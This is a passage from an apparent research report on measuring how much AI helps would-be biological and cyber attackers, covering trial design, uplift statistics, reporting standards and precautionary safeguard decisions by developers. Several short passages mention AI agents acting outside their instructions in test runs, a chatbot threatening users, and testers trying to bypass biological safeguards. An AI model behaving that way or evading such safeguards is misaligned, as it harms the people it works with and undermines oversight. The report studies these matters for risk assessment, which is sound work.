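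Methods without a control group have the opposite bias. METR (2026) also used a language model to estimate, from transcripts of AI-assisted work, how long the same tasks would have taken an experienced engineer alone. Speedups estimated this way tend to be too high, because people use AI where they expect it to help and for minor extras they wouldn't otherwise have made. Someone who does a task ten times as fast with AI therefore probably doesn't produce ten times as much value. The two methods together suggest a range, but METR can't say how far either is from the truth.

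Economists can sometimes use existing records instead of recruiting participants. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and relied on differences in when the firms adopted AI coding tools. They found that AI raised coding productivity but that output rose less, partly because colleagues needed longer to review code that agents had helped to write. Firms choose when to adopt AI, so the early adopters may have differed from the rest in other ways. Researchers also couldn't use this approach to study biological attacks, because no company holds comparable records of groups making weapons.

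Biology trials may soon have the same problem as METR. Active Site accepted only volunteers who were willing to be randomly assigned to a group. As students come to rely on AI, fewer may agree to eight weeks without it, and those who do may be the ones who would have benefited least from using it.

### People learn, and attackers don't volunteer

How much a model helps can depend on who is using it. An interviewee at an AI company thought a complete beginner with AI would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. In Active Site's AI group, some people hardly used the models, while others exchanged 1.4 million tokens (word fragments) with them.

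Another interviewee said that people often confuse present and future skill at using a model. A trial can measure how well people use a model today, but a developer deciding whether to release it usually needs to know how well people will use it over the next few years, once they have practised and others have built tools around it. Researchers can train participants before the trial, as Active Site did for four hours, but they can't teach skills that nobody has developed yet.

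Participants also know whether they have been given AI. People with AI may persist longer because they expect it to work, and people without it may give up because they feel disadvantaged. Researchers can still hide the group assignments from the staff who judge the results. In Active Site's trial, the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration throughout, which suggests that expectations didn't greatly distort the result. However, participants may not report their effort and frustration accurately.

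Researchers can't recruit terrorists for a study, so they use students or professionals, whose motives are different. Even law-abiding specialists can be hard to recruit. One interviewee had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. One group of volunteers also can't represent every kind of attacker because, as Chan and colleagues note, attackers differ. A lone attacker mainly gains information from AI but still has to do the laboratory work. An organised group can divide the work among its members. An insider at a laboratory may already be past the checks that would stop the other two. AI might add little relative to a state's existing capabilities, but a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms because the state has specialists and equipment to exploit it.

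### How quickly does a result go out of date?

Luca Righetti, who worked on Active Site's trial, wrote in an essay for METR that careful trials don't fit companies' release schedules. Four frontier models launched during the trial, and a company typically has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its deployment.

Preparing the trial also took longer than the eight weeks in the laboratory. Four people spent more than a year designing and testing the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting 153 participants. The trial cost $1.9 million (about $12,400 per participant), which is comparable to the total cost of a major written benchmark. Righetti estimates $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and gives $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology test. Detecting a doubling of novices' success rate would require a trial of about 500 people.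 That would cost $6.2 million at the same cost per participant, but probably less because most of the costs are fixed.

Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money, especially people who can organise such a complicated operation. His essay also advertises jobs at Active Site, so he has a reason to stress this, but the cost comparison supports his view. Money still matters in some cases, as METR's pay cut suggests.

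After the trial, the results have to reach the people who need them. The midpoint of Active Site's trial was in late July 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their paper on 18 February 2026, about seven months later. If an ability doubles at regular intervals, it grows during a delay by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time).

A quantity that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, during a seven-month delay. By December 2026 the delay had reached 17 months, and the factor was about 19.

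The four-month doubling time describes recent growth in the length of software tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It may not hold for biology. If the relevant ability doubled once a year, it would grow by a factor of only 1.5 in seven months. Growth in task length also doesn't translate directly into uplift. A model that can handle tasks 3.4 times as long may greatly help novices who fail because they choose the wrong materials, but do little for those who fail because they contaminate their samples.

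Some parts of a result last longer than others. Active Site's finding that 6.6% of novices succeeded with the internet alone should stay useful for years, because people's manual skills change much more slowly than models do. Righetti considers this baseline one of the trial's main contributions, since experts had disagreed about it. A finding that AI does help also lasts, because newer models without safeguards will probably help at least as much. A finding that AI doesn't help much goes out of date as models improve, but a developer would want to cite it when releasing a new model.

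Righetti proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year alongside the usual tests. If each took seven months to reach publication, the newest result would always be between seven and 13 months old. If models' ability doubled every four months, it would have grown by a factor of 3.4 to 9.5 in that time. Running four trials a year would reduce the upper figure to 5.7. Keeping two trials a year but publishing each within two months of its midpoint would reduce the range to 1.4 to 4. Faster publication would therefore help more than doubling the number of trials, and it would require fewer staff, who are scarce.

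### Obstacles that speed doesn't cause

Even if AI companies stopped releasing new models, researchers could still test only a few of the ways someone might cause harm. To keep a trial manageable, they have to choose one path and close off the others. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one path doesn't rule out uplift on another. Righetti says Active Site's trial directly addressed only one threat model, and he expects trials with teams of experts working on new weapons to be much harder to design.

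How much we can learn about other paths by testing one depends on how closely they are related. Suppose AI has an independent 10% chance of helping a great deal on each of ten paths. The chance that it does so on at least one is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If a trial rules out one path completely, the chance falls only to 61%. But if AI tends to help with all ten or none of them, ruling out one is strong evidence about the other nine. Righetti leans towards this second view, because models' scores on tests in different subjects tend to rise together. The paths may still have different bottlenecks, and a score on a written test doesn't show what those are.

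Ethics review sets further limits. Volunteers can't make a real weapon, however good the containment, and they must be free to leave. In Active Site's trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and Hong and colleagues counted them as failures, though a real group might pressure its members to stay. An ethics board also had to approve the trial's protocol and every amendment to it. This protects participants but makes it harder to adjust a trial quickly when a task proves too difficult.

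An attacker could use a full report of a successful trial as a guide, because it would describe which steps AI made easier and how participants got the help they needed. Before Hong and colleagues published, an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks and approved publication. Such reviews can keep the most sensitive details from the public, but withholding those details leaves outside scientists with less to check.

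Companies also keep results private for commercial reasons. Three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were not expected to be published, for reasons of security or commercial confidentiality. When companies do report a trial, they often leave out basic details. One interviewee complained that readers of a model's documentation often can't tell whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned an attack. Besides the two laboratory trials described earlier, Anthropic ran one with eight people in 2025. Gupta and colleagues list it as finding no evidence of uplift and reporting no statistical method.

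Researchers who work with companies can negotiate the right to publish, but their bargaining power varies. Chen and Stratton's data partner could check their paper for proprietary information but did not review its scientific content. A researcher who depends on an AI company for access to a model without safeguards may find it harder to get similar terms.

Unpublished studies can bias the public record in either direction. If companies hold back the trials with the largest gains because those are the most dangerous to describe, the published ones will make AI look safer than it is. Holding back small trials that found nothing has the opposite effect. Outsiders can't tell which is happening without at least a list of the trials that companies have run.

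Even published results can be hard to combine. Kelly and colleagues point out that organisations use "uplift" to mean different things. RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance, while AISI has used it for help to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for the difference between one version of a model and the next, which need not involve people.

### Which obstacles have a remedy?

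Paskov and colleagues rate each challenge by how well standard remedies from other fields still work. The table lists each rating with the best available remedy and the problems that remedy would leave unsolved.

| Challenge | Do standard remedies work? | Best remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model changes mid-trial | Little precedent | A fixed version from the provider | The fixed version falls behind |
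| "Without AI" is hard to define | Inadequately | Comparison with both the internet and existing AI | More participants needed |
| The control group gets AI | Inadequately | Supplied devices with AI blocked | Less realistic conditions |
| Skill with AI varies and grows | Inadequately | Training and skill tests | Skills that people will develop later |
| Participants know their group | Inadequately | Assessors who don't know | Participants' own expectations |
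| Real attackers won't take part | Largely | Volunteers with similar skills | Motives, secrecy and persistence |
| Tasks cover few paths | Largely | Trials of more paths | Paths nobody has tested |
| Details stay secret | Largely | Full reports for approved readers | Less public scrutiny |
| Results go out of date | Largely | Faster publication and repeat trials | Models released since the last trial |

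Paskov and colleagues' ratings mostly reflect how new each challenge is, which is a poor guide to how much of it researchers can solve. Silent updates are the newest problem and among the easiest to fix, because a provider only has to keep an old version running for a few months. The standard remedies for recruitment are rated largely adequate. That seems right for a study of lawyers or programmers, since a researcher with enough money can hire them, but it seems less right for a study of terrorists, where the standard remedy is to recruit other people in their place.

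METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade reluctant developers to work without AI for a few days. It could also set the tasks itself so that developers couldn't hold any back, but it would then learn less about the work they really do. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but METR expects that this would deter even more developers and make any effect harder to detect.

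## Which data would do most to replace the remaining assumptions?

Even a perfectly run trial measures only one risk factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds. A funder who can pay for one more study needs to know whether a better figure for that factor would improve the whole estimate, or whether studying something else would be more useful.

### Ranking studies by how much they narrow an estimate

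Consider an invented example. An analyst estimates expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts a year, the chance that each one succeeds and the harm per success. She thinks her figure for attempts could be ten times too high or too low, her figure for success three times and her figure for harm 30 times. If all three were wrong in the same direction, the result would be out by 10 × 3 × 30 = 900 times. That is unlikely if the errors are independent, because some of them will probably cancel out. The factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and independent errors in a sum combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

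√[(log 10)² + (log 3)² + (log 30)²] = √(1 + 0.23 + 2.18) = 1.85

Since 10^1.85 is about 70, the estimate could be about 70 times too high or too low. The analyst can then repeat the calculation, treating each factor in turn as if a study had measured it perfectly.

| Factor measured perfectly | Uncertainty left in the total |
|---|---|
| None | About 70 times either way |
| Success | About 61 times |
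| Attempts | About 36 times |
| Harm | About 13 times |

A trial that measured success perfectly would barely reduce the overall uncertainty, because uncertainty about success contributes only 0.23 of the 3.41 under the square root. Narrowing the range for harm from a factor of 30 to a factor of 25 would help just as much.

These widths are invented, and in a real assessment they would also be judgements. But the survey that accompanied Active Site's trial supports the same conclusion. Parry and colleagues found that forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose only about fourfold when they imagined that half of the novices with AI succeeded instead of 5%. The middle half of the forecasters' original estimates spanned a factor of 200. So even a startling trial result would have changed the typical forecast by much less than the forecasts already differed from one another. The estimates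 were closer together in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts, which can produce agreement without new evidence about attackers.

### When a trial is enough

The ranking changes if the question is how much AI multiplies the risk:

*risk with AI / risk without AI = change in attempts × change in success × change in harm*

A factor that AI doesn't affect cancels out of this formula, however uncertain its size. If AI changes only the chance of success, a trial can provide nearly the whole answer. Active Site's pooled estimate of uplift for the core tasks is uncertain by less than a factor of two either way, compared with a factor of 70 for the analyst's total. AI might also lead more groups to try. If the analyst thinks it doubles the number of attempts, but could be wrong about that by a factor of two, the multiplier becomes uncertain by a factor of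 about 2.5, still far below 70.

A developer deciding whether a new model is more dangerous than the last one should therefore pay for trials, provided the volunteers are reasonably representative of attackers. Data on attempts and harm would be more useful to a government deciding whether the total risk is tolerable.

Narrowing a range is worth nothing, however, to a developer that would apply the same safeguards anywhere within it.

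### What each assumption would need

The table applies this reasoning to the main assumptions in current assessments. The prices in the first row come from Active Site's trial. The other times and costs are rough guesses.

| Assumption | Data needed | Possible study | Who holds the data | Time and cost | Result that would change a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with AI still fail at laboratory work | Success rates with current models | Repeat of Active Site's trial | Nobody yet | About a year; $1.9 million, or up to $6.2 million to detect a doubling | A gain of 15 percentage points |
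| Experts gain little in the laboratory | Time and success with and without AI | Trial with expert teams | Nobody yet | More than a year, including pilots; cost unknown | Teams halve their time, or pass a step they usually fail |
| Written test scores indicate real help | Scores and trial results for the same models | Trials every six months | Developers and trial teams | About two years for four trials | Scores rise and uplift doesn't, or the reverse |
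| Attackers get round safeguards no better than testers | Skilled hours per successful bypass | Paid contests that record effort | Developers | Weeks; tens of thousands of dollars | A bypass within a few hours |
| Few users seek help with attacks | Confirmed misuse per million sessions | Analysis of usage logs | Developers | Months; mainly staff time | A lasting rise after a release |
| AI agents seldom meet the conditions in which they break rules | Share of ordinary sessions with those conditions | Random sample of transcripts | Developers | Weeks; staff and computing | One session in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000 |
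| Cyber risk models are roughly right | Attacks and losses by type of victim | Forecasts checked against later claims | Insurers and incident responders | At least a year; cheap | Losses far outside the forecast |
| Few groups attempt biological attacks | Failed and abandoned plots | Review of closed cases | Police and intelligence agencies | Years; mostly secret | Many more plots than the public record shows |
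| A successful biological attack causes a certain amount of harm | Spread and detection of past outbreaks | Epidemic modelling | Health agencies | Months; modest cost | A large change in the chance of a major epidemic |

For three of the rows, developers already have the data or could collect it within weeks. Those studies are also much cheaper than laboratory trials, so the main obstacle is probably getting developers to run them and publish the results.

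### Trials every six months

In Righetti's proposal for METR, developers would keep running written tests on every new model, and the twice-yearly trials would show how scores on those tests relate to novices' success. Suppose a model that scores 50% on a written test multiplies novices' success by 1.3, and one that scores 70% doubles it. A developer could then guess that a model scoring 60% has an effect somewhere between those two, without waiting for a trial of that model.

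Trials of Active Site's size would be too imprecise for this. Judging from its interval for the core tasks, a second trial's estimate would have to be about 2.4 times the first for the difference to be statistically significant, so researchers couldn't tell an uplift of 1.3 from an uplift of 2. Because most of a trial's cost is fixed, two large trials would probably be better value than four small ones.

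Righetti also suggests a continuous trial for periods when developers need constant evidence. Researchers would keep recruiting novices and give each new model to the next group. They could compare several models with the same internet-only group, as long as neither the recruits nor the internet changed much. Companies could pool money for such trials, or government AI institutes could run them.

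The plan works only if a developer can respond when a trial finds more uplift than expected. A company that hosts its own model can tighten the safeguards, and Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company that has published a model's weights can't take them back. Righetti also excludes cases where the stakes between trials are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

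### Trials with expert teams

Righetti wants researchers to pilot trials with experts now, so they have time to refine the methods. Research on new weapons requires stricter oversight, and success is hard to define. Active Site could check whether a novice had completed a known procedure, but a team trying to design something new may have a promising idea that takes years to test.

Measuring time as well as success would make small expert trials more informative. Suppose 12 teams each do one harmless design task with AI and a similar one without it, in random order, and luck alone typically makes a team's two times differ by a factor of about 1.6. The typical ratio across the 12 teams would then be uncertain by a factor of about 1.4 either way, so if AI halved the time, the researchers would almost certainly detect the effect. The main weakness is that a team that uses AI first may apply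 what it learned to the second task, which would make AI look less helpful than it is.

A cheaper first step would be to give Active Site's existing tasks to people with a year or two of laboratory experience. The tasks have been through ethics review once, and the novices' results would provide a comparison.

### Forecasts before results

A trial is easier to interpret if people record beforehand what they expect and what each possible result would mean to them. Otherwise those who dislike the result can decide afterwards that the tasks were unrealistic. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggests also asking specialists and decision-makers, before a trial starts, how well its tasks represent the real activity. Most forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey thought that success at Active Site's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to construct an influenza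 virus, so they can't easily dismiss a future result by calling the tasks irrelevant.

Registered forecasts can also show whether a trial is worth running. The middle half of the forecasters expected a 2026 repeat to produce a result within a narrow range. Under the simple formula that fits their answers, any result in that range would put the median outbreak risk between 0.32% and 0.35%. By their own account, a repeat would hardly change their minds unless the result surprised them. The best argument for running a second trial is that the first one did surprise them.

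### Shared tasks and fixed models

Researchers tend to design their own tasks, which makes their results hard to compare. Several people Paskov and colleagues interviewed want a group of organisations to build shared libraries of tasks, so that no single team bears the whole cost. If these libraries included how often people completed each task without AI, researchers could choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Recording results for each step would also preserve information about people who didn't finish.

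Developers might train models on published tasks, deliberately or not, so the organisers would have to keep some tasks private and replace the others from time to time.

Shared tasks are most useful when model versions are fixed. Paskov and colleagues suggest that providers label each version of a model and its settings, and give researchers secure access to old versions without releasing them to the public. Researchers could then give this year's model to one group of novices and last year's to another, and have both groups do the same tasks in the same month. Any difference beyond chance would be due to the models, whereas a difference between trials held a year apart could have other causes.

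### Learning from staggered releases

Companies often release a product in stages because they can't supply everyone at once. If server capacity or geography determines who gets a model first, researchers can compare those who have it with those still waiting. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees thinks companies and academics have neglected this opportunity, which takes little extra effort because the companies would stagger the release anyway.

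To take an invented case, a developer releases a model in one region in March and in another in June. Between those months, reported losses from online fraud rise by 30% in the first region and by 20% in the second. If fraud would otherwise have grown equally fast in both, the model raised losses by about 8% (1.3/1.2). But fraudsters in the first region can cheat victims in the second, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Comparing regions this way suits frequent events such as fraud, or changes in how fast people work. It can't show an effect on biological attacks, because there would almost certainly be none in three months, with or without AI.

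Comparing users with and without access also fails if the company chooses users based on who they are. Hindustan Times reports that in September Anthropic began giving vetted life-science professionals more access to its models' biology abilities. These professionals were presumably less likely to misuse a model than people Anthropic had not approved, so comparing the two groups would provide little evidence about the model.

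Changes to safeguards could also provide data. In August, according to the same newspaper, Anthropic updated the filters on Claude Fable 5 so that they wrongly blocked about 85% fewer biology questions. If a company made such a change two weeks early for a random half of its users, it could compare confirmed misuse in the two halves and learn how much, if at all, the looser filter reduced safety.

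### Data that developers already hold

Developers can study misuse in their usage logs without having staff read everyone's conversations. For example, a model can summarise each conversation without identifying details and group similar summaries together. Staff see only the groups that contain enough people, and outside researchers could receive totals without seeing any text. This protects privacy but hides the cases that matter most to a risk assessment. If the minimum is 50 users, staff will not see that four people asked how to spread a pathogen.

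Finding such rare cases requires an automatic filter, and its false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose one session in a million involves real planning for an attack, and a filter catches 99% of those but flags one harmless session in 1,000. In a million sessions, it will flag about 1,000 harmless ones and the one real case. A developer that reported the number of flagged sessions would mostly be reporting errors. It would have to check a random sample of the flagged sessions by hand and publish how many were real. Even then, the developer's logs would miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computer.

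For AI systems acting outside their instructions, the most useful missing number is how often ordinary sessions have conditions like those in AISI's runs, and it may be one of the easiest to get. A developer could randomly sample 100,000 ordinary agent sessions and use a model, with human checks, to count those in which the agent had internet access and no permitted way to finish its task. If the count were 30, the 95% interval would be about 20 to 43 per 100,000, which would replace the hundredfold gap between guesses of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 with a twofold range. Incident reports could then list the number of sessions with such conditions, the number in which something went wrong, and which safeguards were on.

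Tests of safeguards also need a denominator, such as the number of days testers spent. OpenAI offers vetted applicants a $50,000 bounty for breaking its biological safeguards, Hindustan Times reports. An unclaimed prize means little unless we know how hard people tried. If skilled testers had spent 300 working days without finding a bypass, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the bypass rate at one per 100 days of work. That would be reassuring about a lone amateur, but less so about a team of ten, who could put in 100 days of work in two weeks.

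### Checking cyber models against losses

Cybersecurity is the best place to test a complete risk model, because losses occur every year. The modellers would publish a forecast for the coming year, agree with insurers beforehand on which claims count, and compare the forecast with those claims afterwards. Comparing only total damage would be too easy a test, because the 90% range in SaferAI's ransomware model is so wide that almost any outcome would fall within it.

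Testing the parts of the model would be more demanding. SaferAI's baseline assumes that each gang makes 200 attempts, which implies 128 successful attacks a year. With 35 attempts per gang, there would be only about 22. If insurers covered one victim in ten, they would see about 13 claims a year at the higher rate and about two at the lower, so a single year of claims would be enough to tell which is closer. The claims would also settle a disagreement about damage, where estimates differ nearly sixfold.

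Insurers usually know the size of the victim, and often how the attackers got in, but not how many people were in the gang, so SaferAI would need to forecast attacks by type of victim rather than by size of gang. Insurers also compete and keep their claims confidential, so a third party would have to collect the counts and publish only totals. Comparing the forecasts with those totals would test the model's estimates for ransomware as a whole, but it still couldn't isolate the effect of AI.

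### What has funding?

The largest new commitment is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the UK government announced in October 2026 with £100 million of public money. *Great Britain*, an article in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer that appears to reprint the government's explainer, describes the lab as an independent non-profit with a scientific advisory committee. OpenAI has promised £100 million in computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models for biology, will also take part.

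The lab will initially work on detecting biological threats earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments. Hindustan Times adds a second objective, ensuring that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but the explainer's list of initial work includes neither that objective nor uplift trials. The lab could make outbreaks less harmful, and its detection work might produce better estimates of how far they would spread, but its present plans don't include measuring how much AI helps attackers. Up to two-thirds of its support will come from two companies, mostly as credits and access to their models. Credits can't pay for laboratory space or volunteers, and an organisation that depends on them might find it awkward to publish unfavourable findings about the donors' products.

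The same package includes an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute's testing and research, and £65 million for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The institute seems more likely to fill the gaps in risk assessments. In a job advertisement from the summer, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, it promises that its chemical and biological team will "hugely scale" its evaluations over the next twelve months. The team already includes virologists and behavioural scientists, whom a human trial would need, although the advertisement doesn't mention a trial.

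The institute can work at the pace of model releases. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model. But those findings came from testing a model, and extra money can't shorten an eight-week trial with people to six days.

Active Site has the most relevant experience, and Righetti's essay presents it as well placed to lead expert trials. However, the essay gives no date or budget for a second trial. The six-monthly trials, shared task libraries and secure access to old models are all still proposals.

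### Reporting standards

Better reporting would make existing studies more useful with little extra effort. STREAM, a standard McCaslin and colleagues published in 2025, sets out what developers should report about chemical and biological evaluations. It covers benchmarks but explicitly excludes randomized trials, as Kelly and colleagues point out. Medical researchers have long had reporting rules for trials, including a version for AI treatments since 2020, but those rules are written for treatments that stay the same.

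Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines to fill the gap. They also define levels of openness, so that stronger claims require more support. At the first level, researchers state what they did. At the second, they share their data and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that both are complete and that the analysis runs. At the highest level, others repeat the work. The first three levels are cumulative. Applied strictly, this rule would keep a biology trial off the second and third levels if its data were too dangerous to share, even if independent specialists had examined everything. Paskov and colleagues' proposal to give approved readers fuller reports would suit such trials better.

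Kelly and colleagues also want new claims to meet a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This makes sense for a company claiming that its product helps people, because it makes false claims rarer. In a safety trial, however, missing a real effect is the more dangerous mistake. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of novices' success, a trial would need nearly 950 participants at the stricter threshold, compared with about 500 at the usual one. A trial of 500 would miss the effect more often at the stricter threshold, and a developer could then report no significant effect. Under the guidelines, researchers should also emphasise the size of an effect and its confidence interval, which partly guards against this.

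The guidelines are a proposal, and companies can ignore them. Regulators could adopt parts of them without waiting for agreement on the rest. Disclosing the length of a trial, the version of the model and the number of participants is rarely dangerous, and outsiders can't interpret a result without these details.

### Inputs that will probably remain judgements

Analysts are unlikely ever to be able to measure how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack. Police files could improve on the public record by showing how many plots people have abandoned. But analysts also need to know how many people would try if AI made an attack easier, and those people may not have thought of it yet. Researchers can't recruit or count them, and they wouldn't answer a survey honestly.

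The harm from the worst attacks will also remain partly a guess. Health agencies have good data on how known diseases spread, and epidemic models can show how much difference early detection makes. But the agencies have no data on a pathogen that nobody has made, and any estimate of the harm depends heavily on how governments and the public would react.

Researchers will still have to judge how closely volunteers resemble attackers, because no ethical trial can include the secrecy, fear and determination of a real plot. They could vary some conditions, for example by making volunteers find their own harmless supplies, and see whether AI's effect changes. The results would inform that judgement but not replace it. No study can measure the risk from threats that nobody has thought to list.

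Analysts can still improve these judgements. If, as in the invented example, narrowing the range of the harm estimate from 30-fold to 25-fold helps as much as a perfect trial, a few weeks of careful work with epidemiologists might be worth more than a $1.9 million experiment. SaferAI's full expert exercise on ransomware cost only $10,000. But the range has to narrow because the experts learned something. If they merely talked one another into agreement, the estimate would look more precise without being more likely to be right.

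## How should decisions be made before the evidence arrives?

Developers release new models every few months, while a good trial can take more than a year to prepare, run and publish. Somebody therefore has to decide on safeguards before the relevant evidence exists. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected when the harm comes. The report makes no policy recommendations.

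A government can act too early or too late. If one had banned chatbots from answering laboratory questions in early 2025, it would have taken a useful tool away from students, and Active Site's trial later found no large benefit to novices that could have justified the ban. But a government that waits may leave itself too little time to prepare. RAND (2026) lists nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, from screening the customers of companies that sell biological materials to sharing warning signs between countries, and cautions that some will take years to build.

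### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies to deal with it. Bommasani and 19 others, most of them from the first group, returned to the subject in a 2025 *Science* article, which *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites. They want policymakers to base policy on evidence and to speed up the production of evidence. The case for the high standard is that a law based on the wrong threat model costs money, keeps safety staff from useful work, and is hard to repeal. The standard applies only to highly committal policies, so governments can still take less committal steps on weaker evidence.

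Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence favours whoever controls the data. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, because lawyers warn them that such documents can lose them a court case. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent years calling for more research to delay regulation.

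Casper and colleagues add that the evidence often looks good until a disaster happens. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes in nine attempts rule out only failure rates above about 28%, at 95% confidence, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

They also criticise five of the 2024 article's authors for not disclosing their ties to technology companies. Readers should have known about those ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong.

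Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, such as by banning the release of a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 such process measures. They accept that these would create some paperwork and that the information gathered might lead to stricter rules later. They don't object to stricter rules if the information is what persuades people.

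The two sides are closer on process rules than their language suggests, since Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and a registry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of what AI researchers around the world agree on, also asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers. The new laws in California and New York consist largely of process rules. The two sides still disagree about how long to wait before adopting substantive rules, and reporting requirements don't settle whether a developer should release a particular model next week.

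### High stakes and unknown odds

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using probabilities of catastrophe to justify substantive rules, such as a ban on publishing model weights. A government would have to justify such a ban to the people who would lose from it. They don't object to companies using these forecasts in their own decisions. For governments, their reasoning favours measures that are worth having whatever the probability of catastrophe. For example, faster detection of outbreaks, one of the aims on RAND's list, would help against natural diseases even if no terrorist ever used AI.

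Others argue that the worst outcomes are bad enough to justify acting even if they are unlikely. OpenAI took this position in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), saying it was not acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon.

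Severity lowers the probability needed to justify a safeguard, but some probability is still needed. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year, including the research it holds up, and halves the chance that a model contributes to an epidemic costing $1 trillion. It is worth the money if the yearly chance without it is above *p*, where

0.5 × *p* × $1 trillion = $100 million, so *p* = 0.02%.

In Parry and colleagues' survey, the middle half of forecasters put the chance of any human-caused outbreak on roughly this scale in 2028 at between 0.005% and 1%. A forecaster who puts it at 1% should support the safeguard even if the model accounts for only a fiftieth of the risk, while one who puts it at 0.005% should reject the safeguard even if the model accounts for all of the risk. Precaution can also be a reason to reject a safeguard, because a filter that delays a vaccine could lead to many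 deaths too.

### Two precautionary decisions

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was such a model. Anthropic could not rule it out, because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some proxy tasks and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. Anthropic's policy requires the stricter safeguards unless the company has determined that a model is well below that level of capability, so it applied them while the question was still open.

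OpenAI made a similar decision two months later, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and use software tools, as "High" in biology. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) admits that there was no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. The test results were mixed:

- On virology troubleshooting questions, it did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score.
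- On questions about errors in laboratory protocols, it beat earlier models but scored below the median expert.
- On ten very hard biology questions, it answered four correctly, while the earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. The testers had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any newer model.
- Seven experts thought it could compress days of research into minutes, but also that its mistakes could cost a semi-experienced user months.

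OpenAI's main argument was that its previous models were already close to the threshold, and that several small improvements could together carry a model across it even if none looked important alone. This reasoning addresses "risk creep", in which a developer compares each model only with the last one. OpenAI applied the same classification to GPT-5's reasoning model, again without definitive evidence.

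Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that releasing ChatGPT agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the approach to other developers.

### Did the later trial show that they were wrong?

Active Site's trial began about a month after Anthropic's decision and had been running for three weeks when OpenAI made its own decision. It tested models from both companies, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so it was a reasonable test of what novices could do if the new safeguards didn't exist. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on the main outcome.

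Invented numbers show how much this should have changed a developer's mind. Suppose that in May 2025 the developer saw a 30% chance that AI tripled novices' odds of finishing the core tasks, and a 70% chance that it made no difference. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would miss one 27% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would correctly find nothing significant at least 95% of the time. After a result that wasn't significant, the chance of a tripling is

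(0.3 × 0.27) / (0.3 × 0.27 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 11%.

If the developer had been worried about a doubling instead, the chance would fall only from 30% to 22%, because the trial would probably have missed an effect of that size. The trial lowers the chance that either model had crossed its threshold, but 11% or 22% could still justify safeguards that aren't too expensive. The decisions also have to be judged on what the companies knew in mid-2025, when most forecasters expected a larger effect than the trial found.

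Anthropic had said it might return to the lower level of protection if Opus 4 turned out not to need ASL-3. A null result in May 2025 would have been a strong argument for doing so. But the result didn't appear until February 2026, and it provided little evidence about the models that had by then replaced Opus 4.

There is less evidence about whether the safeguards worked. Most participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty getting sensitive information. However, the trial wasn't a direct test of Anthropic's classifiers, because Anthropic had designed them to block extended help with making a weapon, not to stop people looking up single facts.

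### What the safeguards cost

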